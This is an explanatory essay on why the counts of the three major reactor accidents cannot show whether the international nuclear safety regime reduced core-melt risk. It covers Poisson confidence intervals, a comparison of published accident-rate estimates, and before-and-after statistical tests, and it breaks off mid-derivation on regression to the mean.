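# Why reactor accident counts cannot show whether international nuclear safety regimes worked

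## The three accidents, the operating record and the international safety regime

Nuclear power plants make electricity by splitting uranium atoms in a reactor core and using the heat to raise steam. If cooling fails or the reaction runs out of control, the fuel can overheat, melt and release radioactive material over a wide area. Three major accidents have melted fuel at commercial plants: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Over roughly the same decades, governments and plant operators built up an international safety regime of standards, conventions, reporting systems and peer reviews through which states and operators influence one another's reactor safety. Does having only three such accidents in some seventy years of nuclear power show that this regime worked?

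Engineers count operating experience in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor in service for one year. Reactors stop for refuelling and maintenance, so their running time is a little shorter than calendar time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ignores the difference for rough estimates.

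The same guide defines core damage as a state in which the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped to the environment. Core melt, which people sometimes wrongly use as a synonym, is a more severe state that can follow, sometimes quickly. At Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of nuclear events from 0 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, introduced it in 1990 with the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial states. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were rated retrospectively because both accidents happened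 before the scale existed.

### The accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators, misled by their instruments, believed the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, so the accident is rated INES level 5 mainly for the damage to the core.

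Chernobyl's Unit 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test at low power. The operators had switched off protective systems and brought the reactor into an unstable state. The reactor's design made this worse, because power rose when cooling water turned to steam and the control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they first entered the core. The power surge destroyed the reactor within seconds. *Chernobyl at 40 years*, in Nuclear News, describes the explosion as the most severe nuclear accident in history, and it is rated level 7, the top of the scale.

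On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency diesel generators and switchgear. Units 1, 2 and 3 lost cooling, and their cores melted over the next few days. In reconstructions that Siu and colleagues cite, the fuel began to move one to two hours after it was first damaged. Fukushima is also rated level 7.

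This record includes three accidents involving five reactors, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. Some analysts also count smaller fuel-melting events, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan and Saint-Laurent in France, which is partly why published accident frequencies differ.

### The operating record

The IAEA keeps the standard tally of reactor-years in its Power Reactor Information System. On 17 January 2026 it stood at 20,551, with 415 reactors in operation and another 23 in suspended operation. IAEA's *Age Distribution* (2026), a 17 July 2026 table from the same database, lists 417 in operation.

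At the end of 2019 the IAEA had counted just over 18,329 reactor-years. The world thus added about 2,200 in six years, or about 370 a year. This is fewer than one would expect from more than 400 working reactors, perhaps because the agency now lists idle reactors separately. The discrepancy matters little here, because a few per cent more or fewer reactor-years is trivial next to the uncertainty from having only three accidents to count.

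The age table shows that 207 of the 417 reactors first supplied the grid in 1986 or earlier, before most of the international regime existed. Most of the regime therefore came too late to shape the original design of about half of today's reactors. It could only change how people run those reactors, what equipment they add and when they shut them down.

### The regime, in order of date

The IAEA's safety standards are the oldest part of the international safety regime. The agency was founded in 1957, and its Statute gives it a mandate to set standards for protecting health and property. In 1974 it began a programme of standards specifically for nuclear power plants. According to the IAEA's *IRRS History*, the agency applies its standards to its own operations and to those it assists, and to a state's other nuclear activities only when that state asks. If a national regulator copies a standard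 into its own rules, operators in that country must obey it as national law. *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issues*, by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, described adherence to the standards as "voluntary and nonbinding" in the years before the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

Two services date from the early 1980s. One is an incident reporting system, now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, through which countries tell one another about unusual events at their plants. It is voluntary, and GAO noted that the public could not see how many incidents had occurred at foreign reactors or how serious they were. The other is the Operational Safety Review Team, or OSART, which sends foreign experts to a plant to compare its practices with IAEA standards. The IAEA's *History of OSART missions* dates the programme to 1982, soon after Three Mile Island, and the first mission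 to August 1983, at Kori in South Korea. By the time of the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), there had been 227 missions and 167 follow-up visits. The experts can recommend changes but cannot order them. They come only when a member state invites them, as the IAEA explained on the programme's thirtieth anniversary, so the agency has little say over which reactors they review.

States responded to Chernobyl by adopting two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident. The Early Notification Convention, in force since 27 October 1986, obliges a state to report an accident that could send radioactive material across a border. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties. The Assistance Convention, in force since 26 February 1987, sets up a framework for emergency help, but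 each state decides whether it can give any, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Both treaties apply mainly after something has gone wrong, so they may well reduce the harm from an accident but have no obvious way of making core damage less likely.

The companies that run the plants formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. WANO traces its origin to Chernobyl, which convinced operators that an event at one plant affected them all. It has sent teams of experts to review members' plants since 1992, beginning with Paks in Hungary. WANO is a private association and its reviews have no legal force. It now reports more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors, which must include some that are not operating.

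The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the central treaty, and it is binding. Experts drafted it between 1992 and 1994, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). States adopted it on 17 June 1994, it came into force on 24 October 1996, and the parties held their first review meeting in April 1999. IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to license its plants, keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and review the safety of its existing reactors. If a reactor needs upgrades that cannot be made, the party should plan to close it as soon as practically possible.

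These duties are broad, however. The treaty is, in its own words, an "incentive Convention", and it commits its parties to principles rather than "detailed safety standards". Each party reports on its own compliance, normally every three years, and the other parties question it in closed meetings. The IAEA explains in lecture slides that the treaty relies on the parties' common interest in safety, not on control and sanction.

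Some parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety take little part in its reviews. The convention's *Summary Report* (2026) on the April 2026 review meeting counts 98 parties, of which 13 filed no report, 11 did not attend and 33 asked no written questions. None of the parties that failed to report or attend has a nuclear power plant, so their inaction is less of a concern for reactor safety. Nearly every country with reactors is a party (Iran, with its plant at Bushehr, is an exception), which is good for the treaty but makes it hard to compare members with non-members.

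Since 2006 the IAEA has also reviewed national regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which grew out of several older review programmes after a joint mission to Romania that January. The IAEA (2018) reported the service's hundredth mission. Here too, a state must request the review, and the findings are advisory. The European Union is a partial exception. NucNet's *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* notes that EU law requires member states to complete a peer review every ten years. Many EU states use the IAEA service to comply.

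After Fukushima, IAEA member states endorsed a voluntary action plan in September 2011 for countries to reassess their plants against extreme natural hazards and host more peer reviews. WANO set up a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries to reconsider its work. In February 2015 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted the Vienna Declaration, a political commitment that left the treaty text unchanged. Its principles cover preventing accidents and limiting long-term contamination, at new plants and, where reasonably practicable, at old ones. The parties reaffirmed their commitment to these principles at their March 2023 review meeting, according to the summary report of the 2026 meeting.

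On the whole, this regime makes only its general provisions binding and leaves the detailed ones voluntary. It can help prevent accidents only if a national regulator or plant operator decides to act on it. Regulators and operators have many other reasons to act, so the regime's contribution is hard to isolate.

### What "it worked" would mean

The regime effect is the difference between the risk that exists and the risk that would exist without the international safety regime. Write λ₁ for the expected number of core damage events per reactor-year in the actual world, and λ₀ for the same number in a world that is otherwise alike but has no regime. As far as preventing core damage goes, the regime effect is then

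λ₀ − λ₁

and it is positive if the regime lowers the risk. Analysts can at least try to estimate λ₁ from accidents or from engineering models. Nobody can observe λ₀. Three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years would be compatible with a regime that had prevented ten others, and equally with one that had prevented none.

The world without a regime is also hard to define. American utilities founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, ten years before WANO, and it would presumably still exist. Neighbouring countries would probably have warned one another about some faults. If only WANO were missing, IAEA missions might do part of its work. An estimate of the regime's effect therefore has to specify which parts are missing and what people would have done instead, and the effect of the whole regime need not equal the sum of the effects of its parts.

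Public statements about nuclear safety often mix the claims that accidents are rare, that reactors became safer, and that the regime made them safer. The IAEA has made all three. Its head, Rafael Grossi, made a claim about the present level of risk when he told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that nuclear energy was on a par with solar and "safer than every other option" (Lederer, 2026, *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*). The IAEA's 2025 review found "steady progress in improving nuclear safety", which is a claim about change. The agency made a claim about cause when, for the fortieth anniversary of OSART, it quoted Grossi as crediting the experts on its missions with supporting continuous safety improvement at plants worldwide.

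Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that accidents are rare requires a rate. Showing that reactors became safer requires rates for at least two periods, measured the same way. Showing that the regime was responsible also requires some stand-in for λ₀. Accidents could be rare because reactors were fairly safe from the start and never improved. Reactors could have become much safer because national regulators demanded it, or because owners did not want to lose an expensive plant. The regime could also have had a large effect while risk stayed flat, if it offset the wear of an ageing fleet.

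The regime's own assessments mostly do not show how much it reduced risk. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports an IAEA analysis of 35 OSART follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018, which found that plant operators act promptly on the reviews' findings. A review can hardly make a plant safer if operators ignore it, but the analysis does not show how much risk the changes removed or whether the operators would have made them anyway. The Convention provides even less evidence. In a survey for GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, half of the parties that responded said that the lack of performance metrics in the national reports limited the treaty's usefulness.

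## What the accident count says about core-melt frequency

The accident record bears only on λ₁, the rate in the actual world. Analysts usually estimate it by dividing the number of accidents, N, by the operating experience in reactor-years, T:

λ₁ ≈ N/T

Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one every 6,700 reactor-years. At that rate, a world fleet of 415 reactors would have an accident about every 16 years. This is strictly a core-melt rate, because all three accidents went beyond core damage to melting, but most of the literature compares such figures with core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage events per reactor-year.

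### How much luck there is in three accidents

Suppose the true rate is exactly 1.5 per 10,000. Each reactor-year is then like a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of an accident, and 20,000 tickets produce three accidents on average. Some histories would have more and others fewer. When there are very many independent chances, each of them very small, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of every possible count. If m = λT is the expected number of accidents, the probability of exactly x accidents is

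P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x. With m = 3, the chance of exactly three accidents is only 22%. There is a 5% chance of none at all and an 8% chance of six or more. A world with no accidents and a world with six could have had equally safe reactors.

In practice, we know the count but not the rate. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) explains the standard solution, which is to find the values of m that would make the observed count surprising. If m were 0.62, three or more accidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. If m were 8.77, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both values by 20,000 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 4.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Statisticians call this interval exact because they calculate it directly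 from the Poisson distribution, without a bell-curve approximation. Over many uses, such intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The top of this interval is 14 times the bottom, and it will narrow only slowly as reactors keep operating. Thirty accidents in 200,000 reactor-years would give an interval of about 1.0 to 2.1 per 10,000 reactor-years, which is good enough for many purposes. At roughly 400 reactor-years a year, reaching 200,000 would take another 450 years.

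It is also easy to mistake an expected number of accidents for a probability. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) discusses a June 2011 French newspaper article by Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche. The article divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by 30 years and by the number of reactors, and got 0.49 for France and 1.22 for Europe. Dessus and Laponche read these as risks of about 50% and over 100%, and concluded that an accident in Europe was certain. But the figures are expected numbers of accidents. Under the Poisson formula, they correspond to a 39% chance of at least one accident in France and a 71% chance in Europe. These chances are still alarming if one accepts the four explosions and the assumption that European reactors are typical.

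Counting melted reactors instead of accidents raises N from 3 to 5 and the estimate to 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The same method then gives an interval of 0.8 to 5.8, which is too narrow because the Poisson distribution requires independent events, and the three Fukushima reactors melted because of the same tsunami. It is better to treat the three accidents as the random events and multiply their rate by the average number of reactors melted in each, 5/3, which gives an interval of about 0.5 to 7.3. This is still too narrow because it treats the average as known, when it comes from only three accidents.

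### Rose and Sweeting's estimate

Member states report events at INES level 2 or above to the IAEA, but the agency keeps these reports public for only 12 months. Rose and Sweeting therefore used lists of accidents from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, which contain the same eight core-melt accidents.

They left out four of the eight accidents because they wanted only reactors that generated power commercially. Windscale in England (1957) made material for weapons. They classed the reactors at Simi Valley in California (1959), Monroe in Michigan (Fermi 1, 1966) and Lucens in Switzerland (1969) as experimental, and thought Lucens had probably not suffered a core meltdown anyway. This left a 1967 accident at Chapelcross in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which they counted once because all its meltdowns had the same cause.

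Four core-melt accidents occurred in the 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. For a world with 443 reactors, Rose and Sweeting expected about three more in the next 25 years, with an interval of 0.82 to 7.7. Reactors have since run for about 5,800 reactor-years without another core-melt accident. At their estimated rate, the chance of a gap that long was about 21%, so it is not very surprising.

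Their list is open to dispute. Another list, compiled by Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Neither is among Rose and Sweeting's eight, even though both involved power reactors. Adding them would raise the estimate to about one in 2,500, which is a large change for two accidents but still well inside the interval that Rose and Sweeting gave.

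### Why the published estimates differ

After Fukushima, several researchers published estimates of this kind, which Siu and colleagues collected in a table. They range from about 1 per 10,000 to 2 per 1,000 reactor-years, a factor of 20. They include two by Cochran, from 2011 and 2012, and one by the risk analyst Raymond Gallucci. Kaiser (2012), in *Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents in Nuclear Power Plants*, used the shortest list of accidents and predicted the next one in about 11 years, with an interval of 3.7 to 52 years. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted only accidents at INES level 7 because they wanted to know how often fallout would spread across borders.

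The table below shows how these researchers reached their figures, along with the estimates by Rose and Sweeting and by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque. The last column divides each count by the 20,551 reactor-years the world had accumulated by January 2026. The counts are unchanged because no power reactor has melted since 2011.

| Estimate | Events counted | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 | Rate over 20,551 reactor-years |
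|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran 2011, reactors of the Fukushima type | 3 | 1,900 | 16 | – |
| Cochran 2011, all power reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | about 15,000 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Cochran 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 4 | 14,500 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Kaiser | 3 | 14,097 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Gallucci 2012 | 6, plus near misses | 14,000 | 1 to 3 | – |

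Cochran got the highest figure by counting only boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, the older General Electric designs that include the Fukushima units. A narrow group has the advantage that its members are more alike. But the three meltdowns made this group interesting, and any group that an analyst defines around an accident afterwards will look dangerous. Siu and colleagues point out that even the plants in this group differ in their cooling systems, their number of diesel generators and the natural hazards at their sites. Gallucci split reactors by location instead, and got 1 per 10,000 for inland American sites and 3 per 10,000 for coastal sites worldwide.

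Researchers also disagree about which events are severe enough to count. Cochran's 2011 list of 11 events includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, Chapelcross, both Saint-Laurent accidents and a 1989 event at Greifswald in East Germany. His 2012 list of six leaves out the events he had marked as questionable. Kaiser counted only events rated INES level 5 or higher, which leaves the three famous accidents. Gallucci accepted level 4 and also used calculated probabilities that certain American near misses would have ended in core damage.

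Lelieveld and colleagues counted only level 7 accidents, which excludes Three Mile Island, so their figure is a rate of very large releases. It almost matches Rose and Sweeting's core-melt rate because both divide four events by nearly the same number of reactor-years. But Lelieveld and colleagues counted Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors, while Rose and Sweeting counted Fukushima once, along with Chapelcross, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The agreement is therefore a coincidence and should not increase confidence in either number.

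Whether Fukushima counts as one event or three matters most when the list is short. Counting it once would halve the Lelieveld figure and cut Cochran's figure for the Fukushima type by two thirds, but would lower his 11 events only to 9. The right count is one for estimating how often the world will face a nuclear disaster, and three for estimating how many reactors will be lost or how much radioactive material is at risk, though an estimate that counts three has to allow for the fact that the reactors failed together.

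For worldwide estimates, the number of reactor-years matters least. It ranges from 14,000 to 15,400 in the table, a difference of 10%. Kaiser (2014), in *Erratum to "Empirical Risk Analysis of Severe Reactor Accidents"*, corrected a mistake in adding up the IAEA's figures, but the main results already used the correct total of 14,097. Restricting the group of reactors can change the number of reactor-years drastically, as it did when Cochran went from 14,400 to 1,900.

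Cochran's worldwide estimate for 2011 is 3.6 times Kaiser's. Counting Fukushima as one event reduces Cochran's 11 events to 9, a factor of 1.2. Dropping the six lesser accidents reduces 9 to 3, a factor of 3. The remaining difference, about 2%, comes from the reactor-years. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an accident, and more sophisticated statistics would not settle it.

Lelieveld and colleagues calculated a rate of one accident in 3,625 reactor-years, but they judged it to be on the high side and rounded it to one in 5,000. With the reactor-years accumulated since then, the four events they counted now give a rate of about one in 5,100.

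Most of these estimates include no statement of uncertainty, but Kaiser's has a 95% interval of 0.44 to 6.2 per 10,000 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues calculated a 90% interval of about 2 to 7 per 10,000 for Cochran's six events. For the United States alone, which has had one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years of light-water reactor operation, they got about 0.1 to 8 per 10,000, which hardly constrains the accident frequency.

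### Adding expert opinion to the count

One response to sparse data is to bring in other knowledge. Bayes' theorem does this by starting from a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed about the rate beforehand, and updating it with the observed accidents. For accident rates, a convenient prior works like an imaginary record of a accidents in b reactor-years. The updated estimate is then

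(a + N)/(b + T)

In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh made an early attempt to estimate core-melt frequency by combining operating experience with expert opinion. The paper appeared in May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island. They started with an estimate from operating experience, including near misses, and modified it using the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which had put the chance of core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They treated that figure as one expert's opinion and modelled the expert's credibility, taking the views of the study's critics into account.

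The approach is sensible, but with so few accidents the prior strongly affects the estimate. If one gives the study's figure the weight of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the estimate from today's three accidents falls from 1.5 to 1.0 per 10,000 reactor-years, and half of the reactor-years behind it come from the prior, not from actual operation. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied two priors from official American studies to their own list of ten accidents and got estimates of 6.0 and 4.4 per 10,000, compared with 6.7 without a prior. Someone who already trusts the engineering models will get a lower figure from the same accidents than someone who does not, so a combined estimate cannot be an independent test of those models.

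### Are reactors alike enough to pool?

The main objection to all of these estimates is that they lump together very different reactors. N/T assumes exchangeability, meaning that reactors, and years, are alike enough for their records to be pooled. Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, argue that they are not, because risk depends heavily on the details of each plant and because owners have made major safety improvements over time, in response both to accidents and to analyses of accidents that never happened. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, calculated core damage frequencies run from about 0.04 to 0.8 per 10,000 reactor-years, a factor of 20. The spread across the world is probably larger.

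NRC analysts use the same statistics for individual components such as pumps, where failures are common enough to count and the assumption of exchangeability roughly holds. They object only to applying the method to whole plants, which they consider too varied.

Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, illustrates the objection with American presidents. By then he was an NRC commissioner and much less keen on accident statistics than in 1979. Assassins killed four presidents in the 211 years from 1789 to 2000, a risk of 1.9% a year, which is 48 times a firefighter's. Apostolakis denies that a modern president faces this risk, because a president in 1865 and a president today are not exchangeable. He also gives the example of an astronaut about to fly a mission that has failed once in five attempts. It matters a great deal whether the failure came on the first flight or the last,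 but N/T is one in five either way.

People who use pooled figures often assume that all reactors carry the same risk, then drop that assumption when it becomes awkward. In testimony printed in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 112-909*, Cochran argued from the worldwide frequency of core melts that "operational reactors worldwide are not sufficiently safe". He then said the next disaster was more likely outside the United States, partly because safety cultures and regulators differ. That is plausible, but it means the worldwide figure is not the right one for American reactors.

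The pooled rate is meaningful despite this objection. If reactors have different risks but fail independently, the total number of accidents still follows a Poisson distribution, and its expected value is the sum of the individual reactors' risks. N/T therefore estimates the average rate over every reactor-year so far. Exchangeability becomes essential when someone applies this average to a particular plant or to next year.

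Forecasts of next year's accident rate depend heavily on the model used. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted several models to the same ten accidents. Assuming a constant rate, they estimated 6.7 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for 2011, but only 0.3 when they let the rate decline steadily over time. A third model, which gives more weight to recent accidents, gave an estimate of 19.5 because Fukushima had only just happened. The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest, and the accidents provide little evidence, if any, about which model to believe.

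Defenders of pooled estimates reply that the accident record is still the only check on the engineering models that is independent of them. A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), known in the United States as a probabilistic risk assessment, can include only the accident scenarios that analysts think of. The accident record also includes scenarios they missed. The Max Planck Society's *Probability of contamination from severe nuclear reactor accidents is higher than expected* gives a similar reason for Lelieveld's team making no allowance for a reactor's age, type or location, which is that nobody had anticipated the disaster in Japan. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a review by the campaign group WISE, cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who found that statistical studies "almost universally" show that such models underestimate the risk.

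Siu and colleagues at the NRC concede part of this. They write that global estimates are "not entirely devoid of value", since a large gap between them and the models can lead modellers to re-examine their standard practices. They say this even though Apostolakis started the project behind their guide in 2013 to answer such criticism, which he thought rested on an oversimplified analysis. The concession has had little practical effect. When a member of the public argued that the licence renewal for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should use accident frequencies from direct experience, the NRC staff rejected the idea.

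*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares three to five core damage events, depending on how one counts Fukushima, with the single event expected from a rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years over the experience up to then. The record is still compatible with that rate, which would produce three or more accidents 32% of the time over 20,000 reactor-years. A rate of 1 per 100,000 would do so only about 0.1% of the time. The count is therefore enough to reject a claim that the average reactor has been that safe over the whole history of nuclear power, but not the same claim about a reactor that opened last year.

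The strongest part of the exchangeability objection is that reactors have improved so much that old accidents no longer represent them. The evidence for this comes from the changes that followed Three Mile Island and later events, such as better operator training and more reliable valves, not from the number of accidents. Anyone who rejects the pooled rate on these grounds has already assumed that reactors became safer, so they cannot use the same three accidents as proof of that improvement when judging whether the safety regime worked.

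The total number of accidents cannot show whether safety improved. A fleet that runs for 20,000 reactor-years at a constant rate of 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years would have three accidents on average. So would a fleet with a rate of 2.9 for its first 10,000 reactor-years and 0.1 for the next 10,000, even though it became 29 times safer. The probability of any given total is also the same for both fleets, so only the dates of the accidents could distinguish them.

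## Testing for a regime effect in the accident record

Of the three accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened before the Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force on 24 October 1996, and Fukushima happened after. If the convention and its related standards and reviews made reactors safer, accidents should have become rarer per reactor-year from about 1996. The rate before 1996 is a rough and poor stand-in for λ₀, the rate in a world without the regime, because parts of the regime are older than the treaty and much else changed over the same decades. If we accept it for now, the next question is whether three accidents can show that the rate fell.

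The world's reactors had run for just over 8,135 reactor-years by the end of 1996, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Power Status in 1996* (1997). Subtracting this from the IAEA total of 20,551 for January 2026 gives 12,416 for the later period. About 80 of the earlier reactor-years came in the last ten weeks of 1996, when the treaty was already in force, so they should count towards the later period. The later count is also probably a few hundred reactor-years too low, because IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) leaves out time that reactors spend in suspended operation, as many Japanese reactors have since 2011. Neither error changes the results below by more than a few per cent.

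### Two accidents before, one after

In round figures, there were 8,000 reactor-years before and 12,000 after. Two accidents in the first period and one in the second give rates of 2.5 and 0.83 per 10,000 reactor-years, a fall of two thirds.

Luck could produce such a fall even if the true rate never changed. In that case, each of the three accidents was equally likely to happen in any of the 20,000 reactor-years, so each had a 40% chance of happening in the first 8,000. The chance that all three did is 0.4³, or 0.064, and the chance that exactly two did is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 0.288. The chance that at least two did is therefore 0.352.

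If the regime had changed nothing, there would still have been about a one in three chance of a split at least as favourable to it as the real one. This probability is the one-sided p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

By the same method, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the later accident rate to the earlier one is about 0.006 to 6.4. So the rate may have fallen by more than 99% or risen sixfold. Using the exact totals, as in the table, makes almost no difference.

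| | Round figures | Exact totals |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years before and after | 8,000 and 12,000 | 8,135 and 12,416 |
| Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, before and after | 2.5 and 0.83 | 2.46 and 0.81 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval for this ratio | 0.006 to 6.4 | 0.006 to 6.3 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| One-sided p-value if Fukushima had not happened | 0.16 | 0.16 |
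| Melted reactors per 10,000 reactor-years, before and after | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.46 and 2.42 |

Counting melted reactors instead of accidents removes the improvement. Two reactors melted before 1996 and three after it, but the later period is about 1.5 times as long, so the two rates are nearly equal. All three later meltdowns followed one tsunami at one site, and counting them as a single accident makes reactors seem three times safer in the later period.

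Even an accident-free record since 1996 would not have been statistically significant evidence of a lower accident rate. Without Fukushima, there would have been two accidents, both in the earlier period, and the chance of that with an unchanged rate is 0.4², or 0.16. Bringing the p-value down to 0.05 would have taken about 28,000 reactor-years without an accident in the later period, which would have lasted until about 2064 at today's fleet size. The result would have been significant today if there had been four accidents before 1996 and none since. This test can therefore detect an improvement quickly only if accidents were frequent before the regime began.

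### How much operating experience a test would need

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose the accident rate without the regime were known to be exactly 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, and the regime cut it in half. How many reactor-years would a test at the 5% level need to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction?

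Reliably detecting a halving of the accident rate would take roughly 80,000 reactor-years of operation. Over that time, an unchanged rate would produce 20 accidents on average and a halved rate would produce 10. Twelve or fewer accidents would count as significant evidence of an improvement, because the chance of so few would be only 4% if the rate were unchanged. If the rate had halved, the chance of 12 or fewer would be 79%.

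The IAEA listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026, and a fleet of that size would take about 190 years to accumulate 80,000 reactor-years. The high projection in the IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) has nuclear capacity growing to 2.5 times its present level by 2050. If the number of reactors grew in proportion, the larger fleet would still need 77 years, and the test would mostly concern reactors that have not been built yet.

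Larger effects are easier to detect. Detecting a tenfold reduction from the same known starting rate would take about 19,000 reactor-years, or 45 years. The time needed grows as the starting rate falls. If the rate without the regime were 2.5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, as some engineering models would suggest, detecting a halving would take 800,000 reactor-years, or about 1,900 years.

All of these figures are too optimistic, because nobody knows the earlier rate. The only direct evidence for it is two accidents in 8,135 reactor-years, and waiting will not add to that. Suppose reactors ran forever and the later rate proved to be exactly 1.25 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. At least four accidents before 1996 would then be needed for significant evidence that the earlier rate was higher. If the earlier rate was 2.5, the chance of four or more was only about 15%. The power of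 a before-and-after test to detect a halving therefore levels off at about 15%.

The power is even lower with the experience accumulated so far. If the regime halved the rate in 1996, from 2.5 to 1.25 per 10,000, the chance of finding a significant improvement in the record up to January 2026 was between 5% and 6%. If the regime had abolished accidents, the chance would have been about 15%. The p-value of 0.35 is therefore no evidence that the regime failed, because the result would very probably have been insignificant even if the regime had succeeded. Researchers who want more power have to study something more common than core melts, such as precursor events.

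A single start date is also a simplification, because the regime grew over decades and a peer review or new standard may take years to change anything at a plant. If the benefit arrived gradually, some of it came before October 1996 and some has yet to come, so the difference between the two periods is smaller than the full effect and even harder to detect.

### The accident-free years since Fukushima

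No power reactor has melted down since the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but this does not show that the reforms that followed prevented one. Based on the IAEA's fleet figures, the world's reactors had accumulated about 14,400 reactor-years when the tsunami struck, and they had added about 6,150 more by January 2026.

Three accidents in 14,400 reactor-years is a rate of 2.1 per 10,000. If that rate had continued, the expected number of accidents by January 2026 would have been 1.3, and the chance of none would have been 28%. If the reforms had halved the rate, the chance of none would have been 53%. A period without accidents is therefore about twice as likely if the reforms halved the rate, but it is not surprising either way.

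A run without accidents also puts an upper limit on the accident rate. If the true rate since 2011 were above 4.9 per 10,000 reactor-years, a gap this long would have happened less than 5% of the time. That limit is more than double the average rate up to Fukushima, so the period since 2011 does not rule out a doubling of the accident rate.

Between Chernobyl and Fukushima, reactors ran for about 10,600 reactor-years without a major core-melt accident, 1.7 times the experience accumulated since Fukushima. That period included the founding of WANO, the adoption of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the first four review meetings under it. Anyone who cited the gap in early March 2011 as proof that international safety regimes had worked would have had better evidence than anyone has now, but Fukushima would have forced them to withdraw the claim within days.

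### Reforms that follow accidents

Much of the regime was created in response to accidents, Chernobyl in particular, and this biases any before-and-after comparison. If an analyst dates a reform from the accident that prompted it, the earlier period will always end with an accident.

Statisticians call the general problem regression to the mean. A more ordinary period usually follows an unusually bad one, whatever anyone does. A town that puts up a speed camera after two crashes in a month will probably have fewer crashes the next month, even if the camera has no effect.

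The size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the accident rate is constant at λ, and governments introduce a useless reform immediately after the second accident. Write T₂ for the number of reactor-years up to that accident. The estimated rate before the reform is 2/T₂. Over many possible histories, the average value of 1/T₂ is λ, so the estimate averages

2λ

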